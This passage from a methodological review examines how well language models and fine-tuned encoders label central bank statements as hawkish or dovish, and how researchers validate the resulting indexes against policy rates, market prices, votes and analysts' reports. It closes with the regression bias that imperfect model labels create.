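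Still, the results are weak evidence that the market data helped. The full system beats the encoder by 4.1 points, but 2.8 of those points come from pooling the 27 versions, and the encoder's score is an average of three runs with no pooling. The main results also don't compare the full system with the same system without the market series.

The full system overtook Gemma 4 with about 240 human-labelled sentences, scoring 0.663. The encoder alone also scored 0.663, so the lead over Gemma 4 came from the human and automatic labels, not from combining the encoder with the rest of the system. With all 1,181 labels, the full system reached 0.702, while the encoder alone had not improved (0.661).

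With 418 test sentences, each score has a margin of error of 4 or 5 points, so the two-point gap between the encoder and Gemma 4 could easily be chance. All 27 versions of the system beat Gemma 4, but they were tested on the same sentences, which may have happened to favor the system. The date split is also stricter for the encoder than for Gemma 4, whose training data includes plenty of text from after 2015 and may include the test itself. Schlee and colleagues add that unusual monetary conditions dominated the seven test years.

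The encoder reached 0.661, compared with 0.717 for the same type of encoder in the original paper, which split the sentences at random, and 0.724 in *FMPAF*. The smaller training set probably explains some of the gap, but a researcher who plans to score next year's speeches should expect a result closer to 0.661.

### Supplying the missing context

Much of the difficulty is that single sentences leave out context a reader needs, and large models are bad at noticing this. Kanganis and Keith asked four of them whether a sentence's stance was clear on its own or needed surrounding text. Surrounding text was needed in 85 percent of cases, but the models answered correctly only 15 to 29 percent of the time because they nearly always treated the sentence as sufficient. When classifying the stance itself, GPT-5 reached 47 percent accuracy and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 29 percent, slightly below a simple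 word-count model. Kanganis and Keith advise economists to fine-tune models.

The Bundesbank's system, MILA, supplies context through a chain of prompts. One prompt has a large model work out the inflation situation from the ECB's staff projections, and another derives the intended stance from the policy decision. The model then receives both answers, along with a few worked examples, and labels each sentence as hawkish or dovish. A further prompt separates moderate cases from clear ones. The score for the whole text is

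(H − D + ½(MH − MD)) / (H + D + MH + MD),

where H and D count clearly hawkish and dovish sentences, and MH and MD count moderate ones. A text with four clearly hawkish sentences, one clearly dovish, two moderately hawkish and one moderately dovish scores (3 + 0.5) / 8, or about 0.44.

The context can change how MILA labels a sentence. In April 2025, the ECB warned that more spending on defence and infrastructure "could also raise inflation". With inflation risks pointing up, MILA labels this hawkish and negative. When the Bundesbank team told it to assume that inflation was below target, the labels changed to moderately hawkish and positive. The change is sensible, because a central bank struggling with low inflation would welcome the boost.

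In the Bundesbank's tests, MILA classified the stance of sentences from Eastern European central banks' minutes with 84 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent for a dictionary. It was 96 percent accurate at identifying whether sentences from ECB speeches had a positive tone, compared with 76 percent for another dictionary. These tests used isolated sentences, so they didn't measure MILA's distinguishing feature, its use of context. They also didn't compare MILA with an encoder or a plain one-line prompt, either of which would be a stronger baseline than a dictionary. In January 2026, the team was still building a test set that includes context.

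Scores from repeated runs of MILA had a correlation of about 0.98, whereas asking a model to score a whole document at once gave correlations as low as 0.6. This is a good reason to score sentence by sentence, although consistent scores can still be wrong.

The Bundesbank uses MILA to check some of its president's speeches before publication. It runs MILA on its own private cloud, partly for data security, which rules out some commercial services. Gambacorta and colleagues warn that sending confidential policy text to an outside server could expose it or breach agreements with news providers. The Bundesbank's November 2025 slides report results from Llama 3.1 70B but list Gemma 3 27B as the model in daily use. Changing the model means repeating the accuracy test, even if the prompts stay the same.

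Jones (2025), an economist at the Reserve Bank of Australia, took the idea of guiding the model further in *Ornithologist* by writing a decision tree for each of 66 topics, such as wages or house prices. A search program finds the topics in a paragraph, and a small language model answers the questions in the matching trees. One question is whether the text describes inflation as a risk, as tolerable or not at all. The software blocks every answer that isn't on the tree, though the model can still choose the wrong one. Anyone who disagrees with a label can see which answer produced it and rewrite the question.

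Jones labeled 100 random paragraphs by following the trees by hand. The better of two small models matched these labels 65 percent of the time and the other 54 percent, compared with 38 percent for always choosing the most common label. The margin of error is about 9 points. Because Jones also wrote the trees, the 65 percent measures how well the model follows Jones's reasoning, not how well it agrees with independent experts.

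Jones describes several errors. The system had no tree for China, so it asked about trade and currencies when the minutes discussed the Chinese economy. Some questions lacked a "none of the above" option, which forced the model to give a wrong answer. The model also sometimes misjudged whether inflation was above target because it picked the wrong number from the text. Jones suggests supplying the actual inflation rate, which can be found without a language model.

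### Learning stance from consecutive statements

Tang and Yang use the previous statement as context and do without human labels in training. Their method, Delta-Consistent Scoring, starts from the long list of numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They run two prompts for each meeting. One asks whether the statement is hawkish or dovish, and the other asks whether it is tighter or looser than the last one. A simple weighted sum of the model's internal numbers turns the first prompt into a stance score z and the second into a shift score r. Training looks for weights that make the two agree, by minimising the average of

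[(zₜ − zₜ₋₁) − α · tanh(rₜ / τ)]².

The first bracket is the change in stance since the last meeting, and the rest is the shift the model estimates by comparing the two statements directly. The tanh function stops extreme shifts from dominating, α is a scaling factor adjusted during training, and τ is fixed. A second term pushes scores away from the middle of the scale. Neither term determines which end is hawkish, so Tang and Yang check the scale afterwards against 15 hawkish and 15 dovish example sentences and flip it if necessary.

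The training rewards consistency, but a consistent score could track something other than stance, such as how gloomy the text is, so it is important to test the method against human labels. Tang and Yang trained on 200 FOMC statements from 2003 to 2025 and tested on hawkish and dovish sentences from the standard test. Their method reached 71.1 percent accuracy with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared with 63.9 percent for prompting alone.

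Those figures look less impressive as counts. Every accuracy in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/83, which suggests that the test had only 83 sentences. If so, the new method got 59 right and plain prompting got 53. That gap is about 7 percentage points, and the margin of error on each score is about 10.

Several of the rival methods also seem to have given the same answer every time. Four rows of the comparison share an accuracy of 53.0 percent and an F1 of 0.693, exactly what a method would score by always choosing the same class if that class contained 44 of the 83 sentences. The fine-tuned encoder from Shah and colleagues got only 43.4 percent, worse than a coin toss on a two-way choice, even though it had trained on sentences from the same collection. This more likely reflects a mismatch in the set-up, for example if the encoder's "neutral" answers counted as errors, than an inability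 of encoders to do the task.

Tang and Yang also report a rank correlation of 0.62 between their scores for whole statements and consumer price inflation over the full period, using a larger model. Within the four policy periods they examine, however, the correlation is weak, at 0.08, 0.08, 0.35 and 0.20. Most of the 0.62 therefore seems to come from differences between periods, such as the near-zero rates of the 2010s and the inflation after the pandemic.

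### What the newest models score

In the most recent broad comparison, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a list and generate no text. The models were TypeSafe's Jev and GPT-6 Luna, used through OpenAI's Decisions API. Both worked from instructions alone on 21 tasks. Thirteen involved classifying a single English or Chinese text, four matching pairs of texts, and four predicting a financial outcome.

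Sentiment in financial news is close to solved by this measure. On Financial PhraseBank, a public set of news sentences from 2014, Jev had an accuracy of 0.92 and GPT-6 Luna 0.96. *BizCompass* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, reports 0.99 for GPT-5 on the same dataset. Classifying central bank stance is much harder. On 1,000 sentences from the standard FOMC test, Jev scored 0.73 and GPT-6 Luna 0.66. *BizCompass* reports similar FOMC figures of 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

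Part of this difference comes from the labels. Readers can usually tell whether a fall in profits is bad news for a company's investors, but the FOMC labels follow rules that a plain definition doesn't convey. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on both public datasets, which would raise their scores.

Fine-tuned encoders beat both decision models on all three tasks where Liu and colleagues had one to compare:

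| Task | Fine-tuned encoder | Jev | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in analysts' reports | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Forward-looking statements in company filings | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Environmental, social and governance topics | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The largest gaps were on fine distinctions. The encoder found 91 percent of vague forward-looking statements, the kind that could appear in almost any company's filing, while Jev found 65 percent and GPT-6 Luna 53 percent. These leads may be somewhat inflated, because the encoders and the three datasets come from the same 2023 research. Liu and colleagues don't show that the encoders had never trained on the test sentences, and an accuracy of 0.99 is high enough to raise the suspicion that they had. The study also had no fine-tuned encoder for FOMC stance, so it can't show which approach is better there.

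The weaker baseline was a simple classifier trained on a model's general-purpose sentence representations, with eight labelled examples per class. At least one of the decision models beat it on 12 of the 13 single-text tasks. The exception was detecting fraud in company filings, which had only 51 test cases. Results on matching pairs of texts were mixed.

The two models did badly on the four prediction tasks. Liu and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that, given a random day when a stock rose and a random day when a stock fell, the model gave the higher probability of a rise to the day when the stock rose. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On three sets of tweets about stocks, the two models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 for the next day's move. On earnings surprises they scored 0.56,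 the same as averaging an older encoder's ratings of the tone of each sentence in the earnings call. So models that label news sentences almost perfectly were little better than chance at predicting what happened next, at least from tweets and transcripts alone.

As of early December 2026, no published stance test appears to cover Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest model tested is GPT-6 Luna, which costs ten cents per million tokens (word fragments) of input and is unlikely to represent what the strongest models can do. The strongest models may well score higher than 0.73, but a researcher who wants to rely on one will have to test it.

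### Testing a model on new texts

*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of how markets react when administrations talk about the central bank, uses a validation design worth copying for news. The study had a language model sort articles into dovish, hawkish and not relevant, then drew 250 for people to check. A random draw would have contained few hawkish or irrelevant articles, so the sample took 100 that the model had labelled dovish, 75 hawkish and 75 not relevant. Three people worked from the same instructions as the models, and the comparison covers DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen on the 224 articles that all three people finished.

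Sampling this way requires weighting the accuracy in each category by that category's share of the full collection, a step that is easy to forget. Suppose a model's labels are right for 90 percent of the articles it calls dovish, 70 percent of those it calls hawkish and 80 percent of those it calls irrelevant. Its accuracy on the 250 articles is 81 percent. If it put 80 percent of the full collection in the dovish category and 10 percent in each of the others, its accuracy there is 87 percent. When comparing the models with the majority label, the researchers dropped ten articles on which all three people disagreed. That's reasonable, as those articles have no majority label, but it removes the hardest cases and makes the models look more accurate.

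Prompts also need testing, on sentences set aside for the purpose. *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the FOMC test, a sentence about tackling the inflation of the 1970s that includes the words "we have one observation and many competing theories". Qwen3-8B labelled it neutral under eight different prompts and hawkish under a ninth, which the researchers had selected using validation data. The ninth prompt is scored as correct because the published label is hawkish. But neutral is surely the better answer, since the sentence is about the limits of historical evidence. Tuning a prompt for a higher score can therefore lead a model to reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

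If a model's stated confidence were reliable, researchers could use it to decide which labels a person should check. Kanganis and Keith asked models to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, grouped answers with similar confidence, and compared the stated confidence with the share that were right. When the task was to decide whether a sentence was an opinion, the two differed by 20 percentage points on average for GPT-5 and by 9 for Claude Opus 4.1. *Interpreting Fedspeak with Confidence* (Yao, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a separate measure of uncertainty for stance labels, which rose with the model's error rate. Researchers can use a measure like that to pick out doubtful sentences for a person to read, even if its values aren't accurate probabilities. They should still check a random sample of the confident answers, because a model that has misunderstood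 the labelling rules may be confidently wrong.

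## Checking text scores against votes, interest rates and prices

Economists usually want to reduce thousands of labelled sentences to one number for each statement, speech or day, which they can plot beside interest rates. That number can be misleading even when most of the labels are right, so it needs to be checked separately against data outside the text.

### From sentence labels to an index

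*From Text to Quantified Insights* (Silva, Moriya and Veyrune, 2025), an earlier paper from the IMF project, lists the encoder's labels for an ECB press release of December 12, 2024, the day the bank cut its rates by a quarter of a point. Of the release's 18 sentences, excluding the closing formalities, the encoder labelled 2 hawkish (H), 4 dovish (D), 4 neutral (N), 5 confidence-building (C) and 3 risk-highlighting (R). Different formulas give quite different scores from these counts.

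| Index | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Net policy sentiment | (H − D) / (H + D) | −0.33 |
| Plain average of +1, 0 and −1 | (H − D) / all sentences | −0.11 |
| Straightforwardness | (N + \|H − D\|) / (N + H + D) | 0.60 |
| Net confidence | (C − R) / (C + R) | 0.25 |

Silva and colleagues use straightforwardness to measure how far a text points in one direction. Oddly, the formula gives a perfect 1 to a statement made up entirely of neutral sentences.

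They also calculate net policy sentiment separately for forward-looking and backward-looking sentences. In this example, one forward-looking sentence is hawkish and three are dovish, for a score of −0.5. One backward-looking sentence is hawkish and one is dovish, for a score of 0. Weighting the two scores by their shares of the hawkish and dovish sentences (4/6 and 2/6) gives the overall score of −0.33.

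With so few sentences in the denominator, a single label can change the score a lot. If the encoder had labeled one of the dovish sentences neutral, the score would have been −0.20. The problem is worse for the Fed's 132-word statements under Warsh. One with a single hawkish sentence and no dovish ones would score 1, the highest possible value.

To compare countries, Silva and colleagues standardise each central bank's score, because some banks always sound more hawkish than others. They subtract the bank's historical average and divide by its standard deviation (a measure of typical spread). This is fine for describing history, but in a backtest the average should include only earlier documents, or a score for 2010 will depend on what the bank wrote in 2024. For their global charts, they weight countries by the size of their economies, so the result mostly reflects a few large central banks.

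### Agreement with the policy rate

Two of the four dovish sentences in the December press release report or explain that day's cut. Without them, the score is (2 − 2) / 4, or zero. The encoder labelled one of the two as forward-looking, although that sentence explains a decision the ECB had already taken. An index built from decision statements will tend to follow the policy rate because the statements announce it.

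Silva and colleagues tested the link between text scores and policy rates across countries with monthly data. They regressed each country's policy rate on its previous value, the text score, inflation, the exchange rate and their other text indexes. They also controlled for fixed differences between countries and for shocks common to all countries in a month. A rise of one standard deviation in the score went with a rise of 0.031 standard deviations in the rate.

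The estimate of about 0.20 percentage points comes from multiplying 0.031 by 6.36, the standard deviation of policy rates in the whole sample. That looks too high for most countries. The rates were standardised country by country, so the right multiplier is each country's own standard deviation. In a country where that is 1.5 points, the effect is about 0.05 points.

They present the regression as a test of whether central banks' words match their actions. One result does support the score. They found no significant link in countries that peg their currency to another, where the peg largely dictates the interest rate. But only 227 of the observations came from these countries, so they could have missed a modest link.

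The Bundesbank made a similar comparison with MILA and found that ECB communication from 2011 to 2024 was broadly in line with economic conditions in the euro area. Some of that agreement is built in, because MILA's prompts include the inflation situation before the model labels a sentence. Its scores would therefore follow inflation to some extent even if the ECB's wording never changed.

Predicting later changes in the policy rate is a harder test for text scores than matching its current level. In the IMF data, a forward-looking score one standard deviation higher preceded a rise of about 0.07 points in the policy rate at the next decision. But central banks usually move in a series of steps, so a statement announcing one cut often precedes another cut whatever its wording. Investors may also have expected the move.

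Comparing the score with market rates addresses that objection, because those rates already include investors' expectations. In advanced economies, the forward-looking score had no statistically significant relationship with later changes in the yields on short-term government bills or long-term bonds. Silva and colleagues suggest that investors there have already priced in the message, while investors elsewhere depend more on the central bank. The estimates for long-term bonds differ, at −0.05 in advanced economies and 0.11 in the rest, but those for bills are almost the same, at 0.055 and 0.058, and only the margin of error is wider in advanced economies.

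They also used overnight index swaps, contracts whose price is close to the average policy rate that investors expect over the contract's life. The estimates below show how many standard deviations the swap rate rises at the next observation when the score rises by one, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Length of swap | Forward-looking score | Backward-looking score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.017 (0.007) | 0.017 (0.013) |
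| 3 months | 0.024 (0.007) | 0.032 (0.020) |
| 6 months | 0.029 (0.008) | 0.034 (0.025) |
| 12 months | 0.036 (0.008) | 0.036 (0.028) |

The table doesn't really support Silva and colleagues' conclusion that markets respond to signals about the future and not to assessments of the past. The backward-looking estimates are at least as large at every length, though much less precise. The regression also controls for the current policy rate but not for the swap rate just before the statement. If investors had expected higher rates for weeks and the central bank then signaled them, the regression would show a positive effect even though the statement did not change anyone's expectations.

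### Separating the wording from the decision

Suppose a surprise rate rise pushes the two-year yield up by 0.10 percentage points, and the statement announcing it scores 0.5. At another meeting, a surprise cut pushes the yield down by 0.10 percentage points, and the statement scores −0.5. The scores correlate perfectly with the changes in yield, even if investors read only the headline.

One remedy is to measure price changes over a shorter period. The ECB publishes its decision half an hour before its press conference, so price changes during the press conference mostly reflect what the president says, though some investors may still be reacting to the decision. Speeches isolate the effect of words better because no decision comes with them. Istrefi, Odendahl and Sestieri (2025) found that three factors explained a large share of the movements in yields in response to the ECB's communication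 between meetings. This communication also helped to identify how monetary policy affects output and inflation in the euro area.

Another remedy is to remove the part of the score that a well-informed reader could have predicted. In a regression this looks like

score = a + b × (rate decision) + c × (economic outlook) + u,

where u is the tone left over. If past statements suggest a score of 0.3 for a quarter-point rise with inflation at 3 percent, and the actual statement scores 0.4, then u is 0.1. The yield change needs the same treatment, by removing the part due to any surprise in the decision itself.

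An ECB blog post describes a two-step version. The first step removes the changes in tone that the outlook for growth and inflation can explain. The remaining changes may still not surprise markets, because officials often air their views between meetings, so the second step keeps only those that came with the market reaction expected from a monetary policy shock. This is sensible for studying the effects of communication, but the market data can then no longer serve as a check, because a series selected for moving markets in the right direction will naturally correlate with them.

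Price changes are also an imperfect measure of policy news. Jarociński and Karadi (2026), in *Monetary policy surprises with imperfect information*, studied changes in interest rates and share prices in the 30 minutes around Fed announcements, speeches and releases of minutes. They separate three causes of a surprise rise in interest rates:

- The Fed reveals that the economy is stronger than investors thought. Share prices tend to rise too.
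- The Fed reacts more forcefully than investors expected to news that was already public. Share prices fall, and the public news would have helped to predict the surprise.
- The Fed tightens policy for reasons that neither explains. Share prices fall, and nothing public predicts the surprise.

A text score that measures policy stance should correlate with the policy part of the surprise. If it correlates mainly with the part that reflects news about the economy, it is probably measuring how upbeat the text is.

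A weak market reaction doesn't prove that a score is wrong. A Banque de France working paper, *Authority, Attention, and the Origins of Monetary Policy Surprises*, studied communications by members of the Fed's Board since 1961. Speeches by members other than the Chair got little press coverage and moved markets little, yet their tone predicted errors in interest-rate forecasts and part of the surprise at later FOMC announcements. When a member was promoted, their remarks attracted more attention and lost their predictive power. Comparing the same person before and after promotion holds their habits of speech roughly constant. If the finding is right, a score tested only against the immediate price reaction would look worst on the speeches where it added the most information.

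### Votes

Unlike market prices, votes can be used to check a model's scores for individual speakers. If a model rates one official as the most hawkish on the committee, that official should be among the first to vote for higher rates.

Committee members usually vote together, which makes it hard to test text scores against votes. If two of twelve voters dissent in favor of a higher rate, a rule that always predicts agreement is still right 83 percent of the time. Checking whether the score placed those two near the hawkish end before the meeting is therefore a better test than overall accuracy. A vote with the majority also reveals little about a member's own view, since officials who would have preferred a slightly different rate often go along. The score should use only speeches given before the meeting, because dissenters often explain their votes afterwards.

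### Comparing the text with the futures market

In *Fed Transparency and Policy Expectation Errors*, New York Fed economists (Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues, 2023) asked whether text from FOMC meetings could improve on a demanding benchmark, the rate forecasts implied by fed funds futures. These contracts pay out according to the average federal funds rate in a given month.

Analysts at the bank labelled about 2,350 sentences by topic and as positive, negative or neutral. Three people read each sentence, and the team dropped any without a majority label. The team then fine-tuned an encoder on these labels, which reached 78 percent accuracy on held-out sentences, and used it to score every sentence in the Fed documents as +1, 0 or −1. They averaged the scores by meeting, topic and group of speakers. The scores measure good and bad news, not hawkish or dovish stance, but the forecasting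 model can learn from past meetings how each score relates to later rates.

The forecasting equation is

future rate − current rate = α + β × (futures forecast − current rate) + γ × (text variables) + error.

If γ is zero, the text adds nothing to what investors already expected. The text variables include the tone on each topic, how often each topic came up, how much members differed in tone, and some of the Fed staff's numerical forecasts. For each meeting, the team trained the model only on earlier meetings whose outcomes were already known. The forecasts run from December 1996 to December 2016.

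These results are for forecasts six months ahead using random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. The typical miss is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Period | Futures alone: typical miss | With text: typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Easing cycles | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| Tightening periods | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Rates near zero | 0.06 | 0.08 |

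The whole gain comes from the easing cycles of 2000–2003 and 2007–2008, when the model at times forecast cuts 1.25 percentage points larger than futures implied. In tightening periods it did somewhat worse than futures.

Fischer and colleagues dated the easing cycles from the peak and trough of the rate, which nobody knew at the time. Any model biased towards predicting lower rates would look good in periods chosen because rates fell. The figures for all meetings therefore better indicate what a forecaster would have gained. They show a fall of about 28 percent in mean squared error, though this improvement depends on two episodes.

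Investors couldn't have used this model, because most of its text comes from transcripts and staff documents that the Fed releases only after about five years. The study measures what investors were missing, but it doesn't show that they could beat the market using statements or speeches.

Fischer and colleagues checked whether public communication after a meeting gave investors the information they had been missing. They gave the model documents from the previous meeting, so investors had already seen the minutes and speeches that followed it. The model's typical error in easing cycles was then 1.05 points, which was still smaller than the error from futures, but its advantage had halved. They also used public minutes to predict the tone of the confidential transcripts. During easing cycles, the predicted tone was too positive, which may help explain why investors expected too few cuts.

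The text seems to have contained information about how policymakers would react, beyond what they knew about the economy. When the team gave the model the following month's employment and inflation data, the text variables kept at least 75 percent of their predictive power. In 2007 and 2008, the most important variables included how often and how negatively the committee discussed financial stability. Investors could see the financial crisis too, but apparently underestimated how much the committee would cut interest rates in response.

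### Analysts and journalists as readers

Professional analysts of central bank announcements provide a check that doesn't depend on prices alone. Ebener and McGregor built their measure from reports by Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley, Société Générale and BNP Paribas. Most of these banks publish a preview before an ECB decision and a recap afterwards.

Before scoring, a GPT model extracted the relevant text from each report, dropping disclaimers and contact details. When a bank published several previews or several recaps for one meeting, Ebener and McGregor averaged their scores. Goldman Sachs's reports begin in 2010 and J.P. Morgan's in 2012, but coverage of most banks is good only from 2018. The charted coverage ends in March 2025.

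The difference between the scores mixes two things. Analysts may write a more hawkish recap because the ECB sounded tougher than they expected, or because they now expect higher inflation. In simplified form, the correction for the second is

change in policy tone = a + b × (change in inflation view) + c × (change in activity view) + interpretation shock.

Suppose the policy tone rises by 0.5 between preview and recap, and changes in the analysts' economic views would normally account for 0.2 of that. The interpretation shock is the remaining 0.3.

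After a hawkish shock, short-term interest rates rose and the euro strengthened with a delay. Activity, prices and employment later fell about as much as they do after a standard interest-rate shock. An economist would expect these results if the analysts had picked up real news about policy. If the shocks had mainly reflected good economic news that the correction had missed, activity should have risen.

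The timing allows other explanations. An analyst writing a recap two days later has seen how yields reacted, and may call the ECB hawkish for that reason. News other than the ECB's decision can also arrive between preview and recap. Most of the coverage starts in 2018, so the ECB's sharp tightening from 2022 probably influences the results heavily. Inflation fell after that tightening partly because energy prices came down, and researchers using a statistical model could wrongly attribute that part of the fall to hawkish communication.

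The scores passed one indirect check: the tone of the reports closely tracked the tone of the ECB's Governing Council, and often shifted before it did. This supports the view that the model was measuring views on policy. It is weaker evidence that analysts were independent judges, since they study the ECB's wording to write the reports. Milo found that Fed communication also moves professional forecasters' economic expectations towards the Fed's own. A text score may therefore match analysts' views because the same announcement shaped both.

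In *Shock Identification with GPT*, Betz, Dix and Streit gathered 11,350 articles on ECB decisions from eleven newspapers in seven countries, and a language model classified 7,585 of them as relevant. GPT then scored how surprising each article made the decision sound, so the method doesn't need a preview. On November 7, 2013, the ECB unexpectedly cut its main rate to a record low of 0.25 percent. A *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* article from that day scored −2, meaning much easier policy than expected.

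The model's summary of that article includes the point that only a tiny minority of analysts had foreseen the cut, so the score partly reflects the analysts' judgment as the newspaper reported it. Eleven newspapers that quote the same economists and market moves don't provide eleven independent assessments.

### Risk language and Granger tests

Silva and colleagues also checked their net confidence index, which compares reassuring sentences with warnings, against the VIX. The VIX is calculated from option prices and measures how much American share prices are likely to swing over the next month. Their data cover 420 months from 1990 to 2025.

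They used a Granger test, which asks whether past values of one series help to predict another once the second series' own past is taken into account. For the VIX (V) and the change in net confidence (C), the equation is

Vₜ = α + β₁Vₜ₋₁ + … + βₚVₜ₋ₚ + γ₁Cₜ₋₁ + … + γₚCₜ₋ₚ + error.

The test checks whether all the γ terms could be zero. If the data make that unlikely, economists say that C "Granger-causes" V, although the term means only that C helps predict V.

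Silva and colleagues tested whether forward-looking confidence predicts the VIX, running twelve versions with one to twelve months of past values. The versions with two and four months reached the usual 5 percent threshold, and two others reached 10 percent. The one-month version was far from both thresholds (p = 0.52), as were most of the longer ones. These results only partly support the paper's claim that confidence predicts the VIX with up to six months of past values.

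The reverse relationship is more convincing for backward-looking language, which past values of the VIX helped to predict in all five versions with two to six months of history. This makes sense because central banks describe market turmoil after it has happened.

Even a consistent Granger result wouldn't show that warnings cause volatility. It would show only that warnings help to predict volatility, as weather forecasts help to predict rain. A central bank that sees trouble building at a large lender may issue a warning in March, and share prices may swing in April when the trouble becomes public. The warning would help to predict the swings even if no investor had read it. The test included only the two series, so it couldn't account for the lender's trouble. Adding other measures of financial stress would help, but only with the causes they captured. Warnings whose timing didn't depend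 on market conditions, such as those in reports with publication dates fixed long in advance, would provide stronger evidence, although the content of the reports would still respond to events.

In the same paper, Silva and colleagues found that sentences classed as addressing the general public were the most reassuring, and those addressing governments contained the most warnings. In crises, the tone became more reassuring towards governments and the financial sector and more cautious towards the public and international audiences. They interpret this as central banks tailoring their messages.

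The encoder assigned sentences in the ECB's December press release to different audiences, although every reader saw the same text. It labeled a sentence about rising incomes allowing households to spend more as meant for the general public, and one about weaker growth as meant for businesses. "Audience" here seems to mean whom a sentence concerns. If so, the finding may be that central banks write more cheerfully about households than about government finances, which isn't evidence that they tailor their message to different readers. The encoder was also only about 70 percent accurate on audience and on tone. A better test would compare separate documents written for different readers on the same subject, such as a decision statement and its plain-language summary.

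### News mood and views of non-banks

The most direct way to check a news index is to ask people what the articles convey, because there is no equivalent of a rate decision to check it against. Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Measuring sentiment news with transformer-based language models*. They used FinBERT, an encoder trained on financial text, to label the sentences in 143,755 financial news articles, then combined the labels into article scores and the scores into a daily index of mood.

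For the human check, 444 people with a financial incentive to be careful rated a sample of 588 articles as positive, neutral or negative. The encoder's scores agreed with the consensus ratings better than two older dictionary-based measures did, and separated the three kinds of article substantially better.

This is good evidence that the encoder improves on dictionaries at scoring individual articles. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the daily index, which also depends on which articles the database contains and how the researchers weight them. Random mistakes on individual articles largely cancel out in a day's average, but a tendency to rate, say, all central bank news as negative would not. Having people read a sample of each day's articles and judge the overall mood would test the index more directly. Whether the index predicts growth or share prices would need a separate test.

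The same design would suit indexes of geopolitical risk and policy uncertainty, which traditionally count articles containing words from fixed lists. An article about a ceasefire can contain as many war-related words as one about an invasion, so a word count can treat them alike. Human raters could check how often a language model avoids this mistake, and researchers could then test whether the correction changes the index much in important months.

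Most checks on the index of ECB attitudes to non-bank lenders have so far been internal. Dalloul and Mimun found that the ECB's tone was mostly negative and became more so over time. The yearly index is almost always below zero from the global financial crisis onwards. It was positive for shorter periods before the crisis and around 2014 and 2015, when European authorities were reforming the rules for the sector. Negative sentences were mostly about risks to financial stability and the need for regulation, while positive ones were mostly about innovation and the smooth working of markets.

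The index looked much the same under two ways of combining the sentences. It was also similar with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, one of which also read the surrounding sentences. The result therefore depends little on which of these models is used. But all three learned from the same hand-labelled sentences, so they would share any mistakes in the labels.

The "perception index" could also have fallen without any change in ECB officials' opinion of non-banks, if they came to mention the sector more often in speeches about financial stability and less often in speeches about market integration. Suppose 30 percent of mentions concern stability before the crisis and 60 percent after it, while the average tone stays at −0.6 on stability and 0.2 on everything else. The index would fall from −0.04 to −0.28. Holding the mix of topics constant would separate the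 effect of changing topics from that of changing opinion.

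## Using model labels in a statistical analysis

Economists often run regressions on a model's labels as if people had assigned them. This can give a badly wrong answer even when nearly all the labels are right. In a hypothetical sample of 5,000 central bank sentences, half come from months with high inflation and half from other months. A model labels 50 percent of the high-inflation sentences hawkish and 30 percent of the others, so high inflation seems to raise the hawkish share by 20 percentage points. But the model wrongly labelled 8 percent of the high-inflation sentences hawkish and made no other mistakes. Expert readers would have found shares of 42 and 30 percent, a difference of 12 points. The model's estimate is therefore two-thirds too high, although 96 percent of its labels are correct.

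A much less accurate model could have got the difference exactly right. If, in both kinds of month, it wrongly labelled a tenth of all sentences hawkish and missed the same number of truly hawkish ones, it would be only 80 percent accurate, but both shares would be correct. Accuracy matters less than whether the errors vary with the other variables in the regression. With central bank text they easily could, because a model may take any mention of inflation as a hint of higher rates.

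### How large the bias can be

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out the bias for two common uses of a label. Define the model's error on a text as its label minus the human label, with hawkish counted as 1 and anything else as 0. When the label is the outcome, as in the example,

slope with model labels = slope with human labels + slope of the error on the explanatory variable.

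Here that is 0.20 = 0.12 + 0.08.

The formula is less simple when the label is the explanatory variable, for instance when an economist asks how much hawkish statements raise the two-year yield:

slope with model labels = λ × slope with human labels + μ.

The term λ is the slope from regressing the human labels on the model's labels. The term μ comes from taking the part of the yield change that the human labels can't explain and regressing it on the model's labels.

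Suppose hawkish statements raise the yield by 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on average, and other statements leave it unchanged. A model labels 100 statements hawkish and another 100 not hawkish, but only 80 of the first group are actually hawkish, as are 10 of the second. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to yields, the estimated effect is (0.80 − 0.10) × 5, or 3.5 basis points. Researchers often describe random mistakes as harmless or even conservative because they shrink the estimated effect towards zero.

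Mistakes related to yields can instead make the estimate too large. For example, the 20 wrongly flagged statements might have come out on days when strong economic news raised yields by 10 basis points, and the model might have mistaken their upbeat language for hawkishness. If yields fell just enough after the other 90 non-hawkish statements to keep the average for all non-hawkish statements at zero, the true effect is still 5 basis points, but the estimate is 7.5.

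A guarantee of high accuracy limits the bias but doesn't remove it. In the inflation example, 96 percent accuracy means the slope can be wrong by at most 0.08, which was the actual error. But if only a tenth of the sentences came from high-inflation months, all the mistakes could fall in those months, and the slope could be wrong by as much as 0.40. This case is plausible because high inflation has been fairly rare in recent decades.

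Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's labels are safe to use in every regression, on every collection of texts, only if they match the human labels everywhere. This result describes the worst case. Many regressions on imperfect labels give roughly correct results, but an accuracy score doesn't show which ones.

### Five models, nine prompts

To see how much this matters in practice, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial news headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral for the company. The oldest was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The others were GPT-4o, its smaller "mini" version, and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. Each model was given the same nine prompts, making 45 combinations of model and prompt, any of which a researcher could defend. The prompts changed the format of the reply, gave the model a persona such as an expert in finance, or asked it to think step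 by step.

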